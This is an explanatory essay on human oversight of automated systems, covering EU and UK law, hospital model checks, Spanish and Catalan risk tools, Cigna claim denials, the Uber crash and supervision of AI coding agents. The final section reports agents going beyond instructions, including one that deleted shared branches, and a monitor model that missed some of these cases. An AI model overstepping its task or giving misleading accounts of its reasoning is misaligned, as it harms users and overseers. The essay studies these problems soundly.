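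Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure that the input data it controls suits the system's purpose. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This last duty is the closest the Act comes to the triggers for fuller review that an organisation might set for itself.

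The article doesn't limit how many cases one overseer may handle. A deployer could appoint trained people with full authority and still give them ten seconds a case, although it would then struggle to claim that they had the necessary support. Authority may not be enough either. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. They were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

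Article 72 requires the provider to gather data from deployers and other sources after release and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. This duty addresses the danger that nobody watches the model once the project ends. But much of the data comes from deployers, so the provider may never learn of errors that the deployers' reviewers miss unless it also has a labelled sample of ordinary cases.

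### How the Act treats planned changes

The AI Act handles updates much as FDA does. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

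The FDA and the AI Act differ mainly in who agrees to the plan. The FDA reviews a change control plan before it approves a device. Under the AI Act, the providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a company that makes hiring software can set the limits on its own future changes. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems, as well as products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws.

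Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This would apply to a hiring model that trains on the records of people it recommended. The Act lets providers choose the method.

After release, national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, investigate a system and order a provider to correct or withdraw it. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Breaking the duties in Article 14 or 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The authorities don't have to re-test each system on a schedule. They depend on reports, complaints and the inspections they choose to make.

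None of the three duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The Commission argued for the delay mainly on the grounds that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The delay means that people affected by these systems wait longer for the protection.

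Some systems will stay exempt even longer. In general, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. This spares companies from reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve old designs. Gerke and colleagues worried about the same incentive in FDA's rules.

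The EU's lawmakers wanted monitoring partly because a system that learns after release can develop new risks. They left the details open because the Act covers uses ranging from exam scoring to border control. The EDPS warns that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave the duties of providers and deployers unclear. It describes Johann Laux's proposals for making oversight easier to check, under which organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate the people who supervise it, and publish the results of tests of how well their oversight works. Those results would provide evidence that Article 14 doesn't require.

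### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit is a typical case. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

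An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every output. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be meaningful, so routine approval isn't enough. The employee must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA produced a score, and a separate lender decided on the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a person at another company signs the refusal.

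The EDPS does not interpret the law in its 2025 paper, but it defines meaningful oversight more strictly than the guidelines do. It considers oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. It also suggests that an organisation should presume its decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and design its oversight to match. The organisation would then have to look at what its reviewers do as well as their job descriptions.

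It is hard to establish from files alone whether an official is checking the software's output. Suppose the software is right in 98% of cases. An official who checks every case and makes no mistakes will agree with it 98% of the time, while one who never checks will agree every time. If an inspector pulls 50 files at random, there is about a one in three chance that even the perfect official's files will show no disagreement. The inspector would learn more from how long the official spends on each case and how they handle cases in which the software is known to be wrong.

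Sampling also has limits under Article 22, because if reviewers examine a random 3% of decisions, the other 97% remain solely automated. The EDPS raises a related fairness concern that people whose cases fall outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. An organisation may therefore need both sampling to monitor its model and individual review to comply with Article 22.

The organisation must be able to show that it complies with the GDPR, and people can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. Authorities don't approve most such systems beforehand or routinely check them afterwards. Article 22 mainly ensures that the reviewer has the power to act. It doesn't address whether a model is drifting, although other parts of the GDPR require organisations to keep personal data accurate and to assess high-risk uses.

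### The UK's 2025 test

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The statute now defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

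The Act also lets organisations make significant automated decisions more freely, provided they tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The government wanted organisations to be more confident about what the law allows when they use automation.

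Under this arrangement, a person often reviews a decision only after it has taken effect, and only if somebody asks. In a hypothetical case, software wrongly refuses 1,000 people a service. If 10% of them ask for a review and reviewers correct 70% of those refusals, 70 people get the correct result and 930 don't. More skilled reviewers could help at most another 30 people. Getting more people to challenge their refusals, or finding the fault through monitoring, could help far more.

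## Oversight in hospitals, public services and cars

Laws and guidelines describe the review people should do, but evidence of what they actually do is patchy, and some of it became public only through a leak, a software fault or a death.

### How many hospitals check their models

The American Hospital Association regularly surveys US hospitals about their computer systems. The person who knows most about a hospital's IT usually answers. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of hospitals using predictive AI with their electronic health records rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Such software estimates, for example, how likely a patient is to return to hospital or miss an appointment. The table covers only hospitals that used predictive AI.

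| Check | At least some models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | not asked | 58% | 18% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the 2024 survey included questions about checks that used data from the hospital or its health system. Local checks matter because a model that works well elsewhere may do worse on local patients.

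An earlier study of the 2023 answers, led by Paige Nong, seems bleaker. It found that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and only 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives similar figures, 62.6% and 45%, for hospitals that checked all or most of their models that year. The 56% not counted as evaluating for bias in Nong's study therefore probably include many hospitals that had tested a few models for it. Chang and colleagues put that group at 29% of hospitals.

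Checks on all or most models became more common between 2023 and 2024, which is evidence against a general decline in oversight. But the survey doesn't follow individual models, so a hospital could test every new model and neglect its old ones without lowering these figures. The question about monitoring was new in 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

The 18% who didn't know whether anyone monitored their models are a warning sign, since the survey went to the people most likely to know. Only about 3% reported no monitoring. In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating models, and about a quarter had four. The survey can't show whether shared accountability leads to more checking or leaves models without a clear owner.

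Nong's team found that hospitals using models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to evaluate those models locally than hospitals using them for billing or outpatient follow-up. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, the researchers suggested that hospitals may wrongly see administrative uses as less risky. Billing was the fastest-growing use in Chang and colleagues' data. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year.

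Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to test them, according to MedTech Dive. These hospitals presumably have staff who can do the testing. But most hospitals get at least some of their models from the company that supplies their health records software.

All these figures are self-reported. A "yes" on monitoring could mean a weekly review or a single look at a chart, and the survey didn't cover how many faults anyone found. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for hospital size, ownership and region, but hospitals more interested in their software may still have been more willing to reply.

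### Device reports and recalls

Reports to regulators could reveal faults that hospitals miss. But the FDA has not had enough time to monitor AI devices after letting them onto the market, according to Medtech Insight's *Postmarket Surveillance Continues To Challenge AI/ML Device Regulators*, which draws on remarks by an agency official.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found 943 reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, but the rest were not necessarily safe. A doctor will notice if a device stops working, but if software misses a tumour and the doctor misses it too, the doctor and patient may not connect the later diagnosis with the software.

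*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI medical devices had been recalled, some more than once, for 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls may mean that testing before release was weak, that scrutiny afterwards was good, or both. Recall counts don't show how many faulty devices stayed in use.

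### The sepsis model that outsiders tested

Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, a health records software company, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model was meant to warn staff early. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre.

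*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means it would give a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

With a specificity of 83%, these results imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and raise about 159 false alarms. Staff see the false alarms only one patient at a time, and a missed case produces no alert for them to judge. To find the miss rate, somebody has to check the records of patients the model didn't flag, as the Michigan team did.

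Epic objected that the study did not account for the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. The study used an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, but its results from one Michigan medical centre may not hold elsewhere. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. Outside scrutiny seems to have led to the correction, but only after hospitals had routinely used the model for years.

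### Spain's domestic violence scores

Public agencies sometimes report how often staff change a system's output. Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who reports domestic violence is to be attacked again. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and the software rates the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women with high ratings may get police patrols and a place in a shelter, while those with low ratings mostly get follow-up calls. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción nº 1/2025 de la SES* (2025).

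AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers can raise VioGén's risk score if they think the danger is greater. Officials told The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) that police accept the score about 95% of the time. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) gives the same figure but attributes it to a 2014 study, so the number may be old and practice could have changed since.

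A wrong score can be fatal. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. She had been tired during the interview and wanted to go home, and neighbours who could have said more told the newspaper that police never questioned them. An officer can correct a score only with information that somebody has collected. One police union says that in some places an officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

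A second official may rely on the same score instead of checking it. In 2016, a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" risk rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020, her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and to protect her.

The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after an assessment, and found that 55 of them (56%) had been rated at negligible or low risk. That share is disturbing, but it is lower than the 83% of all active cases that police had classified as facing little risk. If the scores carried no information, about 81 of the 98 women would have been in the low groups. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly. Protection also probably saved some women with high ratings,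 which would make the scores look less informative than they are.

The interior ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that fall is due to VioGén. The ministry has refused to open the algorithm to outside audit. It dismissed Eticas' audit for relying on only 31 interviews, according to an elDiario.es report in the AI Incident Database. Eticas had offered to examine the system from the inside for free.

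Spain's government announced an overhaul of its domestic violence system in January 2025 (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). In March 2026, Madrid's regional government asked for a review of the new version because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Four cases are too few to show whether the new version is better or worse.

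### How to read an override rate

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks, including whether a prisoner will reoffend. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter the results, and about 100 "validators" then confirm or change the risk level. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a senior official estimates that the validators agree with the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more", but this is not a published count.

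An override rate of 5% looks like rubber-stamping, but it could also come from careful reviewers of a good system. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change, and f the share of correct outputs that they change by mistake. Then

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Very different kinds of review can give the same result:

| Outputs that are wrong (e) | Wrong outputs changed (h) | Correct outputs changed (f) | Override rate |
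|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 13% | 3% | 5% |

The reviewers in the first row are perfect, and those in the second do no better than if they changed outputs at random. A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either, since reviewers may be replacing correct outputs with wrong ones.

The override rate sets an upper limit on h, the share of errors that reviewers correct. Each correction requires changing an output, so h is at most the override rate divided by the error rate, e. If 20% of outputs are wrong and reviewers change 5% of all outputs, they correct at most a quarter of the errors.

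RisCanvi shows why even this limit needs care. According to an official 2014 report, the tool rated 77% of the prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. A later analysis of the same data found that 82% of the prisoners it flagged did not reoffend. Together these figures imply that about 110 of every 1,000 prisoners reoffended. The tool would have flagged 85 of them, along with about 383 who did not reoffend, so its rating would have disagreed with the outcome in about 408 cases. If validators had changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings and been right every time, they would have fixed about one in eight of these disagreements.

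A single outcome doesn't show whether a forecast was reasonable. A prisoner with a 20% chance of reoffending will probably not do so, yet a medium rating may still be reasonable. Of the women VioGén rated low risk, 14% reported further harm, but those ratings may also have been reasonable. To judge the reviewers, researchers would need to know what information the reviewers had when they made their decision, and whether it supported a different rating.

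The Catalan figures have other weaknesses. Eticas reports that the only detailed study the authorities have released covers 410 prisoners, and the prison service has since adjusted the tool's thresholds. The official's estimate of agreement is more recent than the accuracy data, so the two may describe different versions of the tool.

An override rate also leaves out everyone the system never assessed. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons from 2017 to 2022 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time. Staff had either not done one or let it expire, so validators had no current rating to correct.

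### Seconds per claim at Cigna

Review times can be more informative than override rates, because nobody can read a medical file in a second. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum and Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica described PxDx, a system used by the US health insurer Cigna. The software compares the code for a test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and picks out claims that don't match Cigna's list of accepted combinations. A company doctor then signs the denials, often in batches.

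Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, so they could have reviewed only a small fraction of the claims carefully. If they had spent all of that time on just 1% of the denials, they would have had two minutes for each.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures. It also says the review doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. A patient may still have to pay the bill, however. If the matching rule is accurate, most of the denials could be correct even though nobody read the files. The 1.2 seconds is evidence about the doctors' review but doesn't measure the rule's error rate.

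Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a doctor. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go forward. A ruling at that stage decides whether the claims are legally plausible, and doesn't establish what the doctors did.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

The strongest field evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 that summarises hundreds of pieces of data on the family, including earlier contact with child welfare, the courts and public benefits.

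Two models produce the score. One estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, and the other estimates the chance of another report about the child. The worker sees the highest result for any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or above, the screen displays a notice that an investigation is mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

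For some time, the software miscalculated part of its input because some database queries returned zero when they should have returned, for example, a count of past events. Workers therefore saw some scores that were too low or too high, though most were correct or nearly so. The county disclosed the fault, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it to test whether workers followed wrong scores. No ethics board would have let researchers deliberately show workers false scores in real abuse cases.

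They recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. They left out cases in which workers had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, and kept 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, spanning the tool's introduction.

Workers used the tool, and they screened in different reports for investigation than before. The share of all reports they screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county could carry out only so many investigations. Among cases whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share screened in rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

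They also did not always follow what the screen showed. When it showed that an investigation was mandatory, they selected 66% of cases for investigation, although refusing required a supervisor's approval. When it showed this only because of an error, they selected 57%.

Workers did not simply follow the displayed score, and this was clearest when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They screened in cases that should have been marked mandatory at roughly the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

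Later decisions suggest that the workers were right to be concerned. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a child-welfare case. Among investigated families in the same group of displayed scores, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. These decisions depend on another official's judgement, so they don't directly measure harm to children.

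The workers had information that the faulty calculation had left out. They heard the call, which might describe an injury or a threat that no database contained. They could also look up a family in the county's records, where its history was still correct, and could find, for example, three earlier reports that the software had counted as zero.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers used this information. The workers had time to look at the records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool gave them a number with no explanation. An explanation listing "earlier reports: 0" might have exposed the fault, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to look at the records themselves.

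The Allegheny result is good evidence that people can correct a system when they have independent information and time to use it. By contrast, doctors in the heart-sound experiment had little information apart from the recording and mostly failed to notice that the AI was getting worse, and doctors at Cigna signed denials without opening the files. The Allegheny result doesn't show that new workers, who have never made these decisions without a score, would do as well.

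The result for scores that were too high is less reassuring. Workers still screened in 57% of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory, and they showed little sign of noticing overestimates among lower scores. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons. The researchers also measured errors against the model's corrected score, which can still be wrong about a family.

The workers often made up for the wrong scores, but the study reports no sign that they realised the software was miscounting. Their good decisions may have made the fault harder to notice by limiting the visible damage. The county still needed engineers to find the fault by comparing the live inputs with the records.

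### The crash in Tempe

In cars, the person is usually on the loop, because the system steers and brakes while a driver watches. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated driving system made a mistake.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and never correctly predicted her path.

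Uber's engineers had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. An alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators weakly and failing to guard against their complacency.

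Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but the NTSB found that managers rarely used them to check whether operators were paying attention. Before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. Both were organisational choices, and they removed two ways of noticing a distracted operator. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and introduced monitoring that could detect inattention during the drive.

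Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This fits Elish's account of how blame falls on the person nearest the machine, although the NTSB spread the blame much more widely in its report.

### Watching the driver

Ordinary drivers now use systems that can steer, brake and keep a distance from the car in front but still require constant supervision. To keep drivers attentive, carmakers mainly use steering wheel sensors that detect whether the driver is holding or turning the wheel, and cameras that track the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a warning, then sounds an alarm, and may finally slow down or switch the assistance off.

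US regulators found that these safeguards were not enough in Tesla's Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated hundreds of crashes. It found that in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to judge, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, so an attentive driver would often have had time to react. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings through a software update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update worked, partly because cars that had received it had crashed.

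Other companies' systems had the same problem. In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Some didn't detect when a driver looked away, and others could be used with a seat belt unfastened. The ratings measure the design of the safeguards, not how many crashes each system had.

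Another IIHS study from 2024 followed 14 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles and received nearly 4,000 reminders to pay attention. They soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but many did other things between reminders and returned a hand to the wheel when prompted. Drivers can therefore give the response the car checks for without paying attention, much as operators of the Therac-25 learned to press a key to continue. The sample was small, and results may differ for other cars or drivers.

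Cameras that track a driver's gaze are harder to fool than sensors that detect a touch on the steering wheel. Under EU law, newly approved car models have needed a distraction warning since July 2024, and the requirement was set to cover all new cars from July 2026. At speeds above 50 km/h, the system must warn drivers who look away from the road for about 3.5 seconds. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 97 metres in that time. The cameras show only where the eyes are pointing, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

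### Which measures become public

| Measure | Where it has become public | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for checking | Hospital survey by Chang and colleagues | Whether they check, and how often |
| Time spent on each case | The Capitol Forum and ProPublica's report on Cigna | Whether the decisions were right |
| Share of outputs changed | VioGén, RisCanvi and Allegheny County | Except in Allegheny, whether the changes were right |
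| Share of errors caught | Allegheny County, for errors caused by the software fault | How reviewers handle other kinds of error |

Organisations can easily report who is responsible, because they need only consult a list of roles. Their logs also hold much of the data on review time and overrides, but the public learned the review time at Cigna from journalists, and the figures for VioGén and RisCanvi are rounded and don't come from a regularly published series. Organisations almost never publish the share of harmful errors that reviewers catch in time, which is the measure that safety depends on most. They can't calculate it from their ordinary logs, because nobody has marked the errors that everyone missed. They would have to re-examine a random sample of cases independently, or plant known errors and count how many their reviewers find.

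## Oversight of AI agents

An AI agent may search files, run programs and send messages during one task, so its reviewer has to judge a sequence of actions, whereas a reviewer of scans or risk scores judges one output at a time. Most of the evidence on how people review agents comes from programmers, who took up agents early. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own Claude models, found that software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions by outside developers.

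### Judging a sequence of actions

Suppose somebody asks an agent to tidy a shared folder, and it lists the files, sorts them by age and deletes the oldest. Listing and sorting are harmless, and the deletion seems to follow from them, but the oldest file may be a signed contract. A reviewer who looks at each action alone could approve all three. In a similar case at Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server.

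Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. Suppose, for illustration, that each action independently has a 1% chance of being a harmful error and a task takes 50 actions. About 40% of tasks would then contain at least one error. If a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, about 14% of tasks would still have an error that gets through. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, that share rises to about 30% of tasks.

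The reviewer is often also the user, who wants the task finished and loses time with every check. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this person has to follow the agent's plan, the tools it chooses, the information it passes to those tools and pages of written reasoning, all while pursuing their own goal. The written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led to an action, so even a user who reads it all may misunderstand what the agent is doing.

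### Prompts, interruptions and later review

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file, which puts the user in the loop. The user can instead switch on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if something looks wrong, which puts them on the loop. They can also check the finished work before anyone else uses it. This review works well for code, because a faulty draft does little harm until somebody installs it, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a file or e-mailing a customer.

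Approving permission prompts can become a habit, much as pressing P did for Therac-25 operators. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It doesn't give the number of prompts or users behind the figure. Like the override rates for VioGén and RisCanvi, the acceptance rate can't show whether the decisions were right.

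Anthropic responded by letting software handle many of the approvals. In "auto mode", low-risk actions go ahead, and a second model examines the others and blocks those that seem dangerous or outside what the user asked for. After repeated blocks, the software stops the agent and asks the user, if one is available.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The software wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed about nine of the 52 cases (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. They are evidence that people sometimes catch an agent's mistakes, but they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, which the software might also be more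 likely to miss.

Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, and arguably a step back for people who check every action carefully. It is unclear how many users check this carefully, or what share of harmful actions they catch. Without knowing that share, nobody can say whether the software does better or worse than the people it replaces.

### What experienced users do

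The February 2026 study of Claude Code covers how people's use of these controls changes with experience.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval of all actions | about 20%, with under 50 sessions | over 40%, by 750 sessions | Sessions |
| Interruptions by the user | 5%, at around 10 sessions | about 9% | Turns |

A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. One session can contain many turns.

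Anthropic infers that users change how they supervise. People who approve each action in advance rarely need to interrupt the agent, but those who let it run must interrupt to stop it. The company argues that effective oversight means being in a position to step in when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

The same numbers fit a less favourable reading, that review is declining. The Decoder, a news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Users who turn prompts off give up the chance to stop each of those actions beforehand, and experienced users as a group interrupt only about one turn in eleven.

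Many interruptions aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct something in about three of every 100 turns.

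The comparison also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. Suppose new users' turns contain ten actions each and experienced users' turns contain 20. Experienced users would then interrupt slightly less often for the same amount of work, at 4.5 times per 1,000 actions compared with five for new users. The longest turns did get longer between October 2025 and January 2026, when the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it has since fallen somewhat. Forty-five minutes is longer than the half-hour for which, according to Bainbridge, people can watch effectively for a rare event. But the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

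Experience may not have caused the changes. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been different from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some newcomers may just be changing a default setting they dislike.

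Other figures in the study are inconclusive. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, or because they were paying less attention. Among outside developers, people were involved in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes wrongly labelled them as involving a human.

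Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure, but as with active learning, it misses the cases where the agent is confident and wrong.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits commercially if people accept that agents can safely act with fewer approvals. Claude also classified the data and judged whether tasks had succeeded, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading most of the underlying sessions. The company is open about these limits, and outsiders couldn't have done the study without its data. But choosing between the two readings would require knowing what share of harmful actions users stop with and without approval prompts, and the study measured only how often users approve and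 interrupt.

### What developers say they check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked developers directly. They interviewed 17 people in July and August 2025, most of them with at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. The interviews revealed four forms of oversight:

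- setting limits before a task, such as listing files the agent must never delete
- planning the task with the agent and dividing it into small pieces
- watching the agent as it works
- reviewing the result

The developers rarely watched agents at work, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. This is evidence against the idea that people who stop approving actions start monitoring them instead. But these developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. They had also put effort into limits and plans, which is supervision that Anthropic's counts of approvals and interruptions would not include.

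The developers did most of their checking after the agent had made its changes, and it was hard work. Code they hadn't written took them longer to understand, and each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts. To cope, they used shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed it. Some skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes. Some trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, including one who released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

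Many developers also treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests are useful evidence, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include. If 20% of an agent's changes are faulty and the tests catch three-quarters of those, about 6% of the changes that pass are still faulty. The figure would be higher if the agent also wrote the tests and built the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. Several developers acknowledged that the shortcut of relying on passed tests is only as good as the tests.

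The developers reviewed some work more closely than other work. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. That seems fair for a prototype, but a developer who trusts an agent on an unfamiliar subject is skipping review where they are least able to notice an error.

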